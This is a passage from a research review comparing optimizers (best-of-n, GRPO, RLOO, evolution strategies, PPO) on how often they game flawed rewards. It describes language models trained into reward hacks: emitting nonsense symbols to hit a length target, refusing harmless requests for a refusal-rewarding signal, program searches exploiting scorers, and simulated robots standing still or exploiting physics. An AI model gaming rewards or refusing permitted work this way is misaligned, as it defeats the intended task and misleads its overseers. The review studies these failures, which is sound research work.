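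Direct alignment algorithms train a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements in place of gold scores and found that the curve earlier fitted to RL also fitted these algorithms, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. Over-optimization evidently does not require an explicit proxy model.

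Khalaf and colleagues explain mathematically why the best-of-*n* curve has a single peak. Under fairly general conditions, the true reward changes direction at most once as *n* grows. When it rises and then falls, they call this inference-time reward hacking, and they call the value of *n* at the peak the "hacking threshold". Two reward models can have different thresholds, so the same *n* may be safe with one and harmful with the other.

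Best-of-*n* also over-optimizes when performance is measured by something more concrete than another model's score. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that best-of-*n*'s accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rises and then falls as *n* increases. In the same experiments, accuracy kept improving with "caution", a method that adapts the RL principle of being pessimistic about uncertain rewards.

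Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no simple law for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With *M* comparisons in the training data and a KL budget of *K*, they find that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

This result comes from a model in which an optimizer picks among answers whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution. A larger KL budget lets the optimizer pick more selectively, but only up to what the preference data can support. Beyond that point, increasing the budget brings no further gain and risks over-optimization.

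Under this law, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises log *M* from 8.0 to 12.6, which increases the attainable gain by only about 25%. Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, on up to 300,000 comparisons. The law explained 97% to 99% of the variation. It held for best-of-*n* and for policy tilting, which reweights the starting model's answers according to their proxy scores. Neither method involves PPO, so the result does not show that RL training follows the same law.

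The law means that the choice of KL budget also determines what a comparison of optimizers tests. At 5 nats, optimizing further against a well-trained proxy may still improve both methods' answers, while optimizing further against a proxy trained on little data already makes them worse.

### Environment steps, computation and the clock

The choice of budget unit caused problems in robotics and games before it came up for reward models. In 2016, Duan and colleagues tested several algorithms, including TRPO and the evolution strategy CMA-ES, on control problems. Milano and Nolfi (2022) report in *Qualitative Differences Between Evolutionary Strategies and Reinforcement Learning Methods* that TRPO did better on 11 of 12 problems, but they consider this result biased because the experiment matched the methods by evaluation steps, even though TRPO needs more computation per step.

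They contrast it with the work of Salimans and colleagues, who, they say, found similar performance for ES and TRPO with equal computation. In the original paper, though, ES needed 3 to 10 times as much data as A3C, another RL algorithm, to match its final performance on most Atari games. ES used about a third of the computation for the same amount of data, because it skips backpropagation, the pass through the network that computes gradients, and trains no value network to predict future rewards. Its total computation was therefore very roughly one to three times A3C's.

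Salimans and colleagues also compared published A3C results after one day with ES results after one hour, which took about the same computation. ES was better on 23 games and worse on 28. For simulated robots, their main comparison was again of data use, and ES matched TRPO with at most ten times as much data.

The two studies used different algorithms as well as different units. One used CMA-ES, which works best when there are few parameters to adjust, and the other used the ES of Salimans and colleagues. The contrast is good evidence that the choice between steps and computation can matter, but we cannot tell from it how much of the 11-to-1 result that choice explains.

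Matching on wall-clock time favours ES still more. ES workers that share random seeds can reconstruct one another's noise, so each sends only one number per episode, whereas policy-gradient workers exchange whole gradients. With 1,440 workers, Salimans and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to walk in under ten minutes. The advantage would be much smaller on a single computer.

These are the main candidates for a budget, with the kind of method that each tends to favour:

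| Unit | What it ignores | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Environment steps | Cost of learning from each step | RL methods that learn a lot from little data |
| Rollouts | Length and cost of each attempt | Methods with long or expensive attempts |
| Tokens | Cost of updating the model's weights | Search with a fixed model |
| FLOPs (arithmetic operations) | Waiting and communication | Methods with cheap updates, such as ES |
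| Wall-clock time | Number of machines | Methods that run well in parallel |
| KL divergence | Effort spent on the search | Best-of-*n*, in proxy reward gained |
| Proxy reward reached | Cost of reaching it | Slow or expensive methods |

In this table, "favours" refers to how much reward a method gains per unit of budget, not how safe it looks, because a method that gains more reward may also find more exploits. Matching on environment steps, for example, makes RL look better at learning but could also make it look more prone to gaming.

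Rollouts are a natural choice when both methods produce complete attempts that take similar compute, and researchers used them in SocioHack, a set of simulated regulations covered in a later section. FLOPs include gradient updates, but they are awkward for best-of-*n* because it repeats its sampling for every question. Suppose an RL run uses as much compute as generating a million samples, and the trained policy then needs one sample per question. Best-of-100 needs 99 more samples per question, so its total compute is lower for roughly the first 10,000 questions and higher after that.

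The level at which researchers match the budget also matters. In *Habitats* (Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama, 2026), language models evolve reward functions, and the researchers train a new policy on each one with the same number of environment interactions. But the population size can change during the search, so the total number of training interactions over the whole search may differ between methods.

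### Proposals, calls and tokens in program search

People who run evolutionary searches with language models usually count proposals (candidate programs). Oved and colleagues argue for counting tokens instead. They used the logs of the 600 runs described earlier to add up the tokens in every model call, including prompts, hidden reasoning, retries and the extra calls that some strategies use to guide the search.

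OpenEvolve used an average of about 23,000 tokens per proposal, EvoX 27,000 and AdaEvolve 34,000. Across individual tasks and strategies, the average ranged from 16,000 to 39,000. On one task, one strategy would have used 1.9 times as many tokens as another for the same number of proposals.

The imbalance is greater when evolution is compared with independent sampling, the usual control, in which the model writes each program from the task description alone. Each sample used only 4,000 to 6,000 tokens. Evolutionary prompts are longer because they include the program to be edited and part of the archive of earlier programs. Matching the number of proposals therefore gives evolution nearly six times as many tokens as the control.

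Oved and colleagues redid the comparison at equal tokens, after removing programs that exploited the scorers. Evolution beat sampling by 5% or less on 12 of the 15 combinations of task and strategy. On the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, it won by 23% to 28%. For OpenEvolve on Cloudcast, the ratio of evolution's score to sampling's was 1.02 at equal proposals, 1.01 at equal model calls and 0.99 at equal tokens. Sampling therefore led only at equal tokens, and the 95% interval for that ratio, 0.97 to 1.12, includes 1.

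Switching from equal proposals to equal tokens had a modest effect overall, reducing evolution's average advantage across the 15 combinations from 8.5% to 6.9%. Matching the budget cannot correct a score that comes from a loophole. The switch did not reduce AdaEvolve's spurious fivefold lead on transaction scheduling, because the search had found the exploit early, using little of its budget.

The remaining advantage also depends on the model. When Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the programs, evolution beat sampling at equal tokens by an average of 30% on the three systems tasks, and by more than 50% on Cloudcast. The pool of independent samples was limited, so the main comparison covers only about a fifth of the evolutionary search, whose scores were still rising. Oved and colleagues therefore treat their margins as lower bounds.

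Tokens are also an imperfect unit. Companies usually charge less for input tokens than for output tokens, and evolutionary search uses many input tokens in its prompts. Evolutionary search would therefore probably compare better at equal prices than at equal token counts.

Other researchers have also found independent sampling to be competitive. Gideoni, Tang and colleagues tested it on nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper in *Random Baselines for Simple Code Problems are Competitive with Code Evolution*. It matched AlphaEvolve on two, and matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system, on eight. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) argues that the main difficulty is designing a good search space, which human experts do, rather than searching it. If the same holds for exploits, how people set up a problem may matter more than which optimizer they run on it.

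Even when the budget's unit and total are fixed, an experimenter can use it for more seeds or longer runs. In a companion study, *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) varied both, using the same three strategies with up to 40 seeds and 200 iterations. On Cloudcast, EvoX had the lowest expected score with one seed and the highest with 40. On PRISM, with a tenth of the full budget, EvoX did best with four long runs and OpenEvolve did best with 36 short ones.

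How the budget is split between seeds and iterations also affects which exploits appear. Only two of AdaEvolve's 40 seeds found the exploit that skips nearly every transaction. A researcher who drew one of the 40 seeds at random would have a 5% chance of seeing it, rising to 15% with three seeds and 44% with ten. AdaEvolve's expected best score on this task stopped improving after about 40 iterations, so extra seeds would have been far more likely to reveal the exploit than extra iterations.

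### One RL policy against three values of n

The ranking of two exploiters can change with the unit even when nothing about the optimizers changes. Suppose that best-of-*n* and RL follow curves of the kind that Gao and colleagues fitted, with invented coefficients. The proxy reward is 0.9*d* for best-of-*n* and 0.5*d* for RL. The gold rewards are

$$R_{\mathrm{bon}} = d\,(0.85 - 0.2d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}} = d\,(0.4 - 0.12 \log d)$$

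and the gap between proxy and gold serves as a rough measure of exploitation. An early RL policy has a KL of 4 nats. It can be compared with best-of-147, which has the same KL, or with best-of-8, which has about the same proxy reward. The last two rows compare a later checkpoint of the RL run with best-of-22,000, again at equal proxy reward.

| Matched on | Method | KL | Proxy | Gold | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
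| KL | RL, early | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| KL | Best of 147 | 4.0 | 1.8 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Proxy | RL, early | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Proxy | Best of 8 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Proxy | RL, late | 29.2 | 2.7 | 1.07 | 1.63 |
| Proxy | Best of 22,000 | 9.0 | 2.7 | 0.75 | 1.95 |

Best-of-*n* has more than twice RL's gap when the two are compared at equal KL, but the same RL policy has the larger gap at equal proxy reward. Later in training, best-of-*n* has the larger gap at equal proxy reward too. A researcher could therefore make either method look like the worse exploiter by reporting only one of these comparisons.

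Comparing whole curves of exploitation against budget avoids much of this problem. Changing the unit of budget stretches or squeezes each method's curve horizontally but doesn't change its heights. In the example, gold reward peaks at about 1.24 for RL and about 0.90 for best-of-*n*, whether budget is measured in KL, tokens or hours. Similarly, if one optimizer's run-level exploit rate levels off at 10% and another's at 60%, the difference between those plateaus is the same in any unit, although which optimizer exploits more at a small budget may depend on the unit.

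Curves also distinguish an optimizer that avoids an exploit from one that finds it later. Neither evolution strategy had found the Q\*bert scoring bug after one hour of training, but one run of one strategy had found it after five. With enough runs, a plot of exploit rate against training time could show whether the other strategy was catching up or had stopped making progress towards the bug.

Researchers can often draw these curves without new training. Oved and colleagues computed their results for every combination of seeds and iterations from existing logs. Experimenters can save checkpoints and record the steps, tokens, computation and time used to reach each one. They can then redraw the comparison in any of those units and see whether the ranking holds.

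## Evolution strategies and GRPO on one language model: tuning effort and discarded runs

Even when optimizers have equal budgets, researchers must choose each one's settings, such as its learning rate, and decide which runs to report. Both choices can change how often an exploit appears. They matter a great deal for Qiu and colleagues' claim that ES is less prone to reward hacking than RL.

Qiu and colleagues made this claim in September 2025 and have not softened it. Their slides for ICML 2026 still list "less tendency to reward hacking" among the advantages of ES. They go further in the revised paper's impact statement, where they call ES "inherently less susceptible to reward-hacking" than RL and other gradient-based methods and infer that models fine-tuned with ES are less likely to lose their ethical guardrails. The paper's only new evidence for these claims comes from one experiment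 with one model and one flawed reward.

### A reward for answers of the right length

Qiu and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters, to give concise answers. For each question they wrote down the shortest correct answer *s*, and they scored the model's response *y* by

$$R = -\,|\operatorname{len}(y) - \operatorname{len}(s)|$$

where len counts characters. The best possible score is 0.

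This reward does not depend on what the answer means. If the question is the capital of France, "Paris" and "Milan" both score 0. A single nonsense symbol scores −4, which is higher than the −26 for "The capital of France is Paris."

Training used only two questions, one of them "3 + 5 =". Evaluation used eight other questions, with 20 sampled answers to each. Both methods ran for 1,000 iterations and generated 30 answers per question in each, so their response budgets were equal. Each setting had four runs with different random seeds.

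For GRPO, the main experiment fixed the learning rate at 5 × 10⁻⁶ and varied β, the strength of the KL penalty, over 11 values from 0 to 1. ES had no KL penalty. The researchers tried three values of its noise scale σ and always set its learning rate to σ/2. These are the results they tabulated, as means and standard deviations across runs, with rewards rescaled so that 1 is a perfect score and 0 is a length error of 2,000 characters:

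| Method | Setting | Reward | KL divergence | Hacking seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | β = 0 | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | Yes |
| GRPO | β = 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | Yes |
| GRPO | β = 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | No |
| GRPO | β = 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | No |
| ES | σ = 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | No |
| ES | σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | No |

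With β at 0 or 0.01, GRPO sometimes produced models that answered in short strings of nonsense symbols. Larger penalties prevented this. ES never produced such a model, although it reached similar rewards with no penalty to hold it near the starting model.

### Why averaging over perturbations might block a hack

Qiu and colleagues think ES tends to avoid hacks mainly because it optimizes a distribution of solutions, so it favours a hack only if many of the noisy copies also score well. They argue that solutions close to a hack usually score poorly, so ES tends to move towards a broad region of good solutions instead.

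They also note that GRPO samples every token, so each answer contains many chances to hit on a nonsense symbol that happens to earn reward. An ES answer follows from a single draw of noise, which they say also gives ES a less noisy estimate of which way to move the weights. RL's estimate gets noisier as answers get longer, which they think makes side effects such as reward hacking more likely.

The results fit this account. ES achieved better trade-offs between reward and KL than GRPO, including in follow-up experiments with four GRPO learning rates. Its runs also gave similar results. Nothing in ES training discouraged drift, so its low KL suggests that it reached a different kind of solution. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge, though, that their hypothesis about how the two methods smooth the reward still needs direct evidence.

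A direct test would take little compute. A researcher could take a GRPO model that writes nonsense symbols, add noise of the size ES uses to its weights a few hundred times, and count how many of the noisy copies still write nonsense. If nearly all of them did, the hack would have many high-scoring neighbours, and averaging over perturbations could not explain why ES avoided it.

### Runs that the averages leave out

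The table covers only some of the settings that Qiu and colleagues tried. They kept a setting if its mean reward exceeded 0.85, which left four of the 11 GRPO settings and two of the three ES settings. They also excluded hacked models from the averages, so the first two GRPO rows describe only the runs that did not hack.

This exclusion may explain why GRPO's average KL is lowest in the row with no penalty, where we would expect it to be highest. Qiu and colleagues report that GRPO without the penalty diverged excessively and gave incorrect answers. The hacked models probably had the highest KL, so removing them would lower the average. With at most four runs per row and standard deviations this large, the pattern could also be due to chance.

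Luck also seems to have affected which settings passed the cut-off. The researchers spaced their ten nonzero penalties evenly on a logarithmic scale, so one was about 0.028. That setting failed, although the ones on either side, 0.0167 and 0.0464, passed. Reward presumably changes fairly smoothly with the penalty, so averages over four runs were probably too noisy to separate good settings from bad ones.

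Qiu and colleagues report that the standard deviation of GRPO's rewards was 15.5 times that of ES's. That figure matches the ratio of the largest GRPO standard deviation in the table (0.062) to the smallest ES one (0.004). ES still looks more consistent if we compare the best-scoring setting of each method, but the ratio falls to just under 5.

Two to four of the eight GRPO runs hacked, compared with none of the eight ES runs in the table. The table does not give the exact GRPO count, but each of the two marked settings must have lost one or two of its four runs, because a standard deviation requires at least two. Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided *p*-value of 0.47 if two GRPO runs hacked and 0.08 if four did.

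Zero hacks in eight runs is also consistent with a true rate of up to about 31% for ES, by the bound used for the Q\*bert runs. The third noise scale adds four more runs without a hack, lowering the bound to 22%. But those runs presumably missed the cut-off, so they would have optimized the reward less strongly.

GRPO did not hack in the two rows with larger penalties either, and one of those rows has nearly the same reward as the best ES row. The experiment therefore supports quite well the narrower claim that ES avoided this hack without a penalty, while GRPO needed one of about the right size. Qiu and colleagues note that the best β probably varies by problem and takes extensive search to find. Avoiding that search is a practical advantage for ES, but it does not show that ES resists hacking in general.

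### Greedy answers and the definition of a hack

ES may also have missed the hack because its copies always wrote their most probable token during training. If a nonsense symbol starts with a probability of one in a thousand, GRPO will occasionally sample it and collect the reward, but an ES copy will write it only if the noise makes it the most probable token. If this decoding rule is why ES missed the hack, averaging over perturbations may have contributed little.

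Researchers could separate the two explanations by running ES with sampled answers. They could not do so by running GRPO with greedy decoding, because every answer in a group would be identical and GRPO learns only from differences within a group.

Qiu and colleagues describe hacking as short responses containing nonsensical symbols in place of words. Looking for such symbols would miss a model that answered "7" to "3 + 5 =", which would also get full reward for a wrong answer. The table gives no accuracy figures, so it doesn't rule out this kind of gaming by either method.

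Qiu and colleagues use KL divergence as a sign of how well a model has kept its original abilities, and they report that it correlates strongly with question-answering performance. This is a reasonable rough check, but changing an "8" to a "7" can make an answer wrong while barely changing the KL divergence. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) derives an upper limit on evaluator disagreement that depends on distance from the base model, but shows that distance alone cannot rank methods by their vulnerability to reward hacking. In his worked example, the behaviour that each method favours depends on where the scoring defect lies. Counting correct answers to the eight evaluation questions would be more informative here than measuring KL.

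### Tuned RL against untuned ES on Countdown

Qiu and colleagues did tune RL on another task, Countdown, so they did not neglect it altogether. Countdown asks for an arithmetic expression that uses given numbers to reach a target. For example, 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 makes 950.

PPO and GRPO were tuned separately for each of seven models, using four combinations of KL penalty and learning rate, while ES used the same settings on all seven. For both RL algorithms, each of the four combinations was the best choice for at least one model, so RL with one fixed setting would probably have done worse. ES still had higher accuracy on every model. The revised paper keeps the tuned RL baselines and adds others that use the default settings of a popular software library.

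Unequal tuning makes that result more convincing, because the extra effort went to GRPO, the method that lost. This reasoning doesn't apply to the conciseness experiment, which tested which method hacks. GRPO again had more settings than ES, 11 against 3, which gave it more opportunities to hack.

In follow-up experiments on conciseness, Qiu and colleagues combined four penalties with learning rates from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁶. At the two lowest rates, GRPO's rewards stayed close to those of the untrained model whatever the penalty. GRPO reached high rewards only with a high learning rate and a low penalty, and that combination often broke the model's answers. If the researchers had stopped at 3 × 10⁻⁶, they would have seen GRPO barely learn the task and probably never hack it.

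### How tuning changes an exploit rate

Unequal tuning biases performance comparisons in favor of the method that gets more attempts, though each additional attempt helps less. If scores are normally distributed across configurations, the best of 20 is on average about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 40 about 2.2.

For exploits, the direction depends on how researchers choose among the runs. Suppose that each configuration of an optimizer has an independent 5% chance of finding an exploit, and that the exploit always scores higher than honest play. If the researchers try 20 configurations and report the one with the highest proxy reward, the chance that they report an exploit is

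$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

A second optimizer with the same 5% chance, run at a single default setting, would show the exploit 5% of the time, so the first optimizer would look nearly 13 times as prone to gaming.

Now suppose the researchers look at each run and discard the ones that behave strangely. If they catch 90% of exploiting runs, each configuration has only a 0.5% chance of producing an exploit that they miss, and the chance of reporting one falls to about 10%.

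| How the researchers choose the run to report | Chance that it uses the exploit |
|---|---|
| One configuration, no tuning | 5% |
| Highest proxy reward of 20 | 64% |
| Highest proxy reward of 20, after catching 90% of exploits | 10% |
| Highest proxy reward of 20, after catching every exploit | 0% |

The optimizer is the same in every row. The example is extreme because it assumes the exploit always outscores honest play. If the exploit scored worse, tuning would favor honest play, and more tuning would make the optimizer look safer.

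In the conciseness experiment, Qiu and colleagues selected in both ways. The reward cut-off favoured settings that optimised the reward strongly, which for GRPO included both settings marked as hacking. Excluding hacked models then had the opposite effect, improving the averages in those two rows. Because they disclosed the exclusion and marked the rows, readers know that GRPO hacked but cannot calculate how often.

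In a real case from model-based RL, tuning came before an exploit. Agents in model-based RL learn to predict how their environment responds and plan with those predictions. In *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021) note that such algorithms often have tens of settings that need expert attention. They replaced the expert with automated searches, including random search and population-based training, which adjusts the settings during training. The searches performed significantly better than human experts, and adjusting some of the settings during training improved performance further.

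One of the tuned agents controlled HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. In Interconnects' *Setting ourselves up for exploitation*, a member of the research team says the agent exploited its simulator and was added to DeepMind's list of specification gaming examples. The tuning procedure optimized for higher reward, regardless of whether it came from a better gait or a flaw in the simulated physics.

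We would expect this result if tuning selects for exploits, but it comes from only one agent. A stronger test would count exploits among all the configurations in the search and check whether the rate rises with reward. Model-based RL may also be an unusually favourable case for finding this effect, since *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning* (Lambert, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes it as more sensitive to its settings than other RL.

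In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) give better evidence that high scores select for exploits. They used RL to train models that answer questions about images, and a much larger model judged which answers were hacks. In several of their settings, hacks were more common among answers to questions where RL had raised the proxy reward than among all answers. This selects among answers rather than training runs, but picking the run with the highest proxy reward should have a similar effect.

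### ES and GRPO without a KL penalty

In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (April 2026), Hoy, Wang and Pan compared ES and GRPO. They switched off GRPO's KL penalty, so neither method had one, and searched for good settings for both. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on Countdown, mathematics, chemistry questions and yes-or-no reading questions, first on each task separately and then on the tasks in sequence.

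They measured accuracy and drift and did not set out to find exploits, so their results cannot confirm or refute the claim about reward hacking. But the results do bear on the evidence Qiu and colleagues offer for it. After training on Countdown alone, ES had the lower KL, 0.21 nats against 0.38 for GRPO, which agrees with the conciseness results. But when training continued through the other tasks, ES changed the model's behaviour on tasks not currently being trained more than GRPO did. Training on mathematics moved the answers to chemistry questions by 0.62 nats under ES and by 0.01 under GRPO.

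Over the whole sequence, ES's drift on other tasks averaged 53% of its drift on the task being trained, compared with 23% for GRPO. These averages come from three seeds, and the ES figure has a standard deviation of 41 percentage points, so the difference is only about 1.3 standard errors. Hoy and colleagues cautiously conclude that ES's KL advantage "is not universal".

The suggestion that ES better preserves a model's guardrails also looks less well supported. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, accuracy fell by 3.7 points under ES and rose by 0.8 under GRPO. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, the score rose by 2.2 points under ES and fell by 1.3 under GRPO. Neither benchmark measures ethical behaviour, but the results give no general reason to expect ES to leave a model's other behaviour unchanged.

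Hoy and colleagues also found that ES moved the weights about 90 times as far as GRPO did. They explain most of this movement as a random walk. In directions that hardly affect the reward, the noise has nothing to correct it, and it accumulates according to

$$\|\Delta\theta\|^2 \approx \frac{\alpha^2 d\,T}{N}$$

where α is the learning rate, *d* the number of parameters, *T* the number of steps and *N* the number of noisy copies. With α = 0.00075, 4 billion parameters, 100 steps and 30 copies, the formula predicts a distance of 86.6. Hoy and colleagues measured 87.3 after the first task. After all four tasks, the prediction is 173.2 and the measurement was 173.0.

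This finding is a problem for the idea that hacked solutions have no good neighbours. The noise in a single ES copy of this model has a length of about σ√*d* ≈ 95, while GRPO's entire Countdown update had a length of 1. ES could hardly learn if copies that far away wrote gibberish, so most directions around the model must be nearly flat. If most directions around a hacked model are equally flat, most of its noisy copies would hack too. That remains an open question because Hoy and colleagues studied models that, as far as anyone knows, had learned their tasks without hacking.

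Dropping the penalty simplifies the comparison by removing a setting that only one of the two methods has, but it does not make the comparison neutral. In the conciseness experiment, GRPO without a penalty was one of the two configurations that produced hacking, so a search for exploits under this design would test GRPO where it seems most vulnerable. A comparison with a tuned penalty is also reasonable, and would show how GRPO behaves when it has been deliberately restrained.

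The number of training steps also reversed one of the rankings. On chemistry, GRPO reached 74.9% accuracy, while ES reached 68.1% after 100 iterations and 76.5% after 300. When Hoy and colleagues trained the model on the tasks in sequence, 300 iterations per task badly damaged performance on earlier tasks, so they used 100 for the sequential results. The drift they report for ES therefore comes from a setting they chose partly to limit forgetting. ES tuned for peak accuracy would probably have drifted more.

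### Three algorithms with the same hyperparameters

Giving every algorithm the same settings seems like the simplest way to avoid unequal tuning. Yao and colleagues did this in July 2026 for GRPO and two related algorithms, RLOO and DAPO. RLOO scores each answer against the average of the other answers in its group, and DAPO is a variant of GRPO that clips its updates differently. All three used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, a KL penalty of 0.04 and groups of eight answers.

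The reward was deliberately easy to game. A model earned 5 points for one exact refusal sentence, 1 point for any other response containing "sorry" or "cannot", and −1 for anything else, with a deduction for long responses. The reward did not depend on whether the request was harmful. A judge model then decided which of the trained model's responses to 500 test questions were hacks, such as refusals of harmless requests.

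GRPO's hacking rate stayed between 48% and 53% at all three model sizes (2, 4 and 8 billion parameters), and RLOO's was 67% to 68%. DAPO's fell from 67.2% at the smallest size to 48.5% at the middle size and 45.5% at the largest. GRPO had clearly the lowest rate at the smallest size, but DAPO's was slightly lower at the largest. Yao and colleagues conclude that the ranking depends on scale, and they recommend GRPO when the reward may be unreliable.

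The same settings affect GRPO and RLOO differently, though. Suppose one answer in a group of eight contains the exact refusal and scores 5, while the other seven score −1. Standard GRPO subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, giving the refusal an advantage of about 2.6. RLOO subtracts the average of the other seven scores and does not divide, giving the refusal an advantage of 6. The reward therefore pushes RLOO more than twice as hard towards the exploit, and a penalty of 0.04 probably restrains it less.

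Yao and colleagues explain the results similarly, saying that GRPO's normalization dilutes extreme rewards. But a researcher tuning RLOO for this reward might have rescaled the reward or raised the penalty, which could have narrowed the gap. The penalty also worked differently in the two algorithms, because RLOO's setup subtracted it from the reward. Qiu and colleagues note that how the penalty is applied can by itself change GRPO's results markedly.

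The reversal between GRPO and DAPO could also be a tuning effect. The best learning rate differed from model to model in the Countdown experiments, so a single learning rate may have suited DAPO better at 8 billion parameters than at 2 billion. Random variation between runs might explain it too. Yao and colleagues do not report how many seeds they used, and with 500 test questions each measured rate has a standard error of about two percentage points, before counting differences between training runs. That error could explain much of the gap between GRPO and DAPO at the largest size, but not the gaps at the smallest.

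GRPO may also have hacked less because it had learned less. At 2 billion parameters, RLOO reached a high reward fastest, followed by DAPO and then GRPO. All three trained for two passes through the same data. Comparing them at equal proxy reward, or training GRPO for longer, would show whether its hacking rate stays near 50% or climbs towards RLOO's.

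## Walking robots that stand still: rewards designed around one algorithm

Engineers who train robots in simulation tune the reward as well as the algorithm. They train a robot, watch it, adjust the reward and repeat until the robot behaves as intended. By then they have tested the reward thoroughly against only one algorithm, and a different algorithm may still exploit flaws in it.

Pagliuca, Milano and Nolfi (2019) ran into this problem in *Efficacy of Modern Neuro-Evolutionary Strategies for Continuous Control Optimization* when they trained simulated robots to walk. Many of the robots trained with OpenAI ES stood still, yet scored better than robots that learned to walk with PPO. In 2022, Milano and Nolfi extended the comparison to two more RL algorithms.

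### A point for every step upright

The robots live in PyBullet, a free physics simulator. They have up to 1,000 time steps to travel as far as they can towards a target. Hopper has one leg and Walker2D has two, and neither can fall sideways. For both, the standard reward at each step is roughly

$$r = v + b - 2.0\,e - 0.1\,s - 0.1\,j$$

where *v* is the speed towards the target and *b* is 1 while the robot stays upright and −1 if it falls. The other terms are costs: *e* for electricity, *s* for the effort of the motors and *j* for joints bent to their limits. A robot that stands motionless for a whole episode earns about 1,000 points from *b* and spends almost nothing on electricity.

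Pagliuca and colleagues ran OpenAI ES and PPO ten times on each of five robots, for 50 million steps per run. ES earned more reward on four of the robots, and PPO earned more on the humanoid. But the intended objective was distance travelled, which they also measured, and PPO's robots were much better at walking to the target. On the four robots where ES earned more reward, it had usually found a posture that the robot could hold without moving. The humanoid trained with ES moved on the spot to delay falling.

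The researchers then redesigned the rewards for ES. On Hopper and Walker2D, they rewarded only speed towards the target, and ES learned to walk. The four-legged "ant" also needed a bonus for staying upright, but only 0.01 points per step.

On the humanoid, the simplified reward led to a different exploit. The robot pushed its joints past their limits for several steps and then reversed its motors. The simulator was already forcing the joints back, so the two torques added up and launched the robot towards the target in an unrealistic jump, and then it fell. Pagliuca and colleagues stopped this with a penalty on the joints and restored an upright bonus of 0.75 to make falls less likely.

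PPO did badly under the redesigned rewards on every robot except the humanoid. On Hopper and Walker2D it never improved. On the other two it improved for a while and then got worse.

### Results for four algorithms

Milano and Nolfi trained each algorithm with and without the upright bonus, again with ten runs per condition. They added TD3 and SAC, two RL algorithms that learn from stored past experience. TD3 trains a deterministic policy, one that always takes the same action in the same situation. SAC trains a random one and rewards it for staying random. The researchers then measured how far the best agent from each run travelled over five episodes. These are the results on Hopper and Walker2D:

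| Algorithm | With the upright bonus | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ES | Stands still | Walks |
| PPO | Walks | Falls after a few steps |
| TD3 | Travels farther than without the bonus | Fails on Walker2D and in some Hopper runs |
| SAC | Similar average distance, with less variation between runs | Walks in most runs |

The contrast between ES and PPO is unlikely to be due to chance. Milano and Nolfi plot distances and do not count the robots that stood still, but even if robots stood still in only seven of ten ES runs and in no PPO runs, the *p*-value would be 0.003. The pattern also appeared in both studies, which used different implementations of PPO.

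Milano and Nolfi also tested a harder task, Bipedal Hardcore, in which a two-legged robot crosses rough terrain. All four algorithms learned to walk without the bonus, and with it the robot travelled less far in every case. If they had tested only this task, they would have concluded that the bonus was a bad idea whichever algorithm they used.

Standing still fits the definition of specification gaming, because the robots earned more reward than PPO's walkers without walking. But it may not be the best way to earn that reward. In a separate test of ES's settings, apparently with the redesigned rewards, Hopper averaged about 2,290 points, all of which would have come from speed. Under the standard reward, a robot that moved like this and stayed upright would also earn the bonus, so it would outscore a motionless robot unless its penalties exceeded about 2,290 points. Standing still may therefore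 be a local optimum, where every small change lowers the score although a much better solution exists. Scoring the walking robots under the standard reward would show whether walking earns more.

An upright bonus does not always lead ES to produce robots that stand still, either. Pagliuca and colleagues also ran OpenAI ES in MuJoCo, another simulator, where the Walker2D robot gets a similar bonus of one point per step. The bonus is worth at most 1,000 points per episode, but ES averaged 5,087, so its robots must have been moving. The exploit seems to depend on the details of the PyBullet robots and on how their rewards balance speed against the other terms.

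### Loopholes that RL had left open

According to Pagliuca and colleagues, PyBullet's rewards were designed for RL. Those rewards could bias a comparison of exploits even if ES and RL were equally prone to gaming.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first draft of a reward has ten loopholes, and that RL and ES would each find three of them, independently of each other. The designer trains with RL, sees three exploits and closes those loopholes. If a second RL run finds nothing new, the reward looks safe. But ES would still find about two of the remaining seven loopholes, so a researcher who compared the two algorithms on the finished reward would see exploits only from ES, because the designer had tried RL first.

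The upright bonus may be an even simpler case. PPO needed it to learn to walk on Hopper and Walker2D and did not exploit it, so a designer working with PPO had good reason to add and keep it.

This kind of bias should also work in reverse, with RL finding loopholes in rewards designed for ES, but the experiments give little evidence of that. PPO mostly failed to learn under the ES rewards rather than gaming them. Pagliuca and colleagues had closed the loopholes that ES found, but PPO rarely learned enough to reveal any others.

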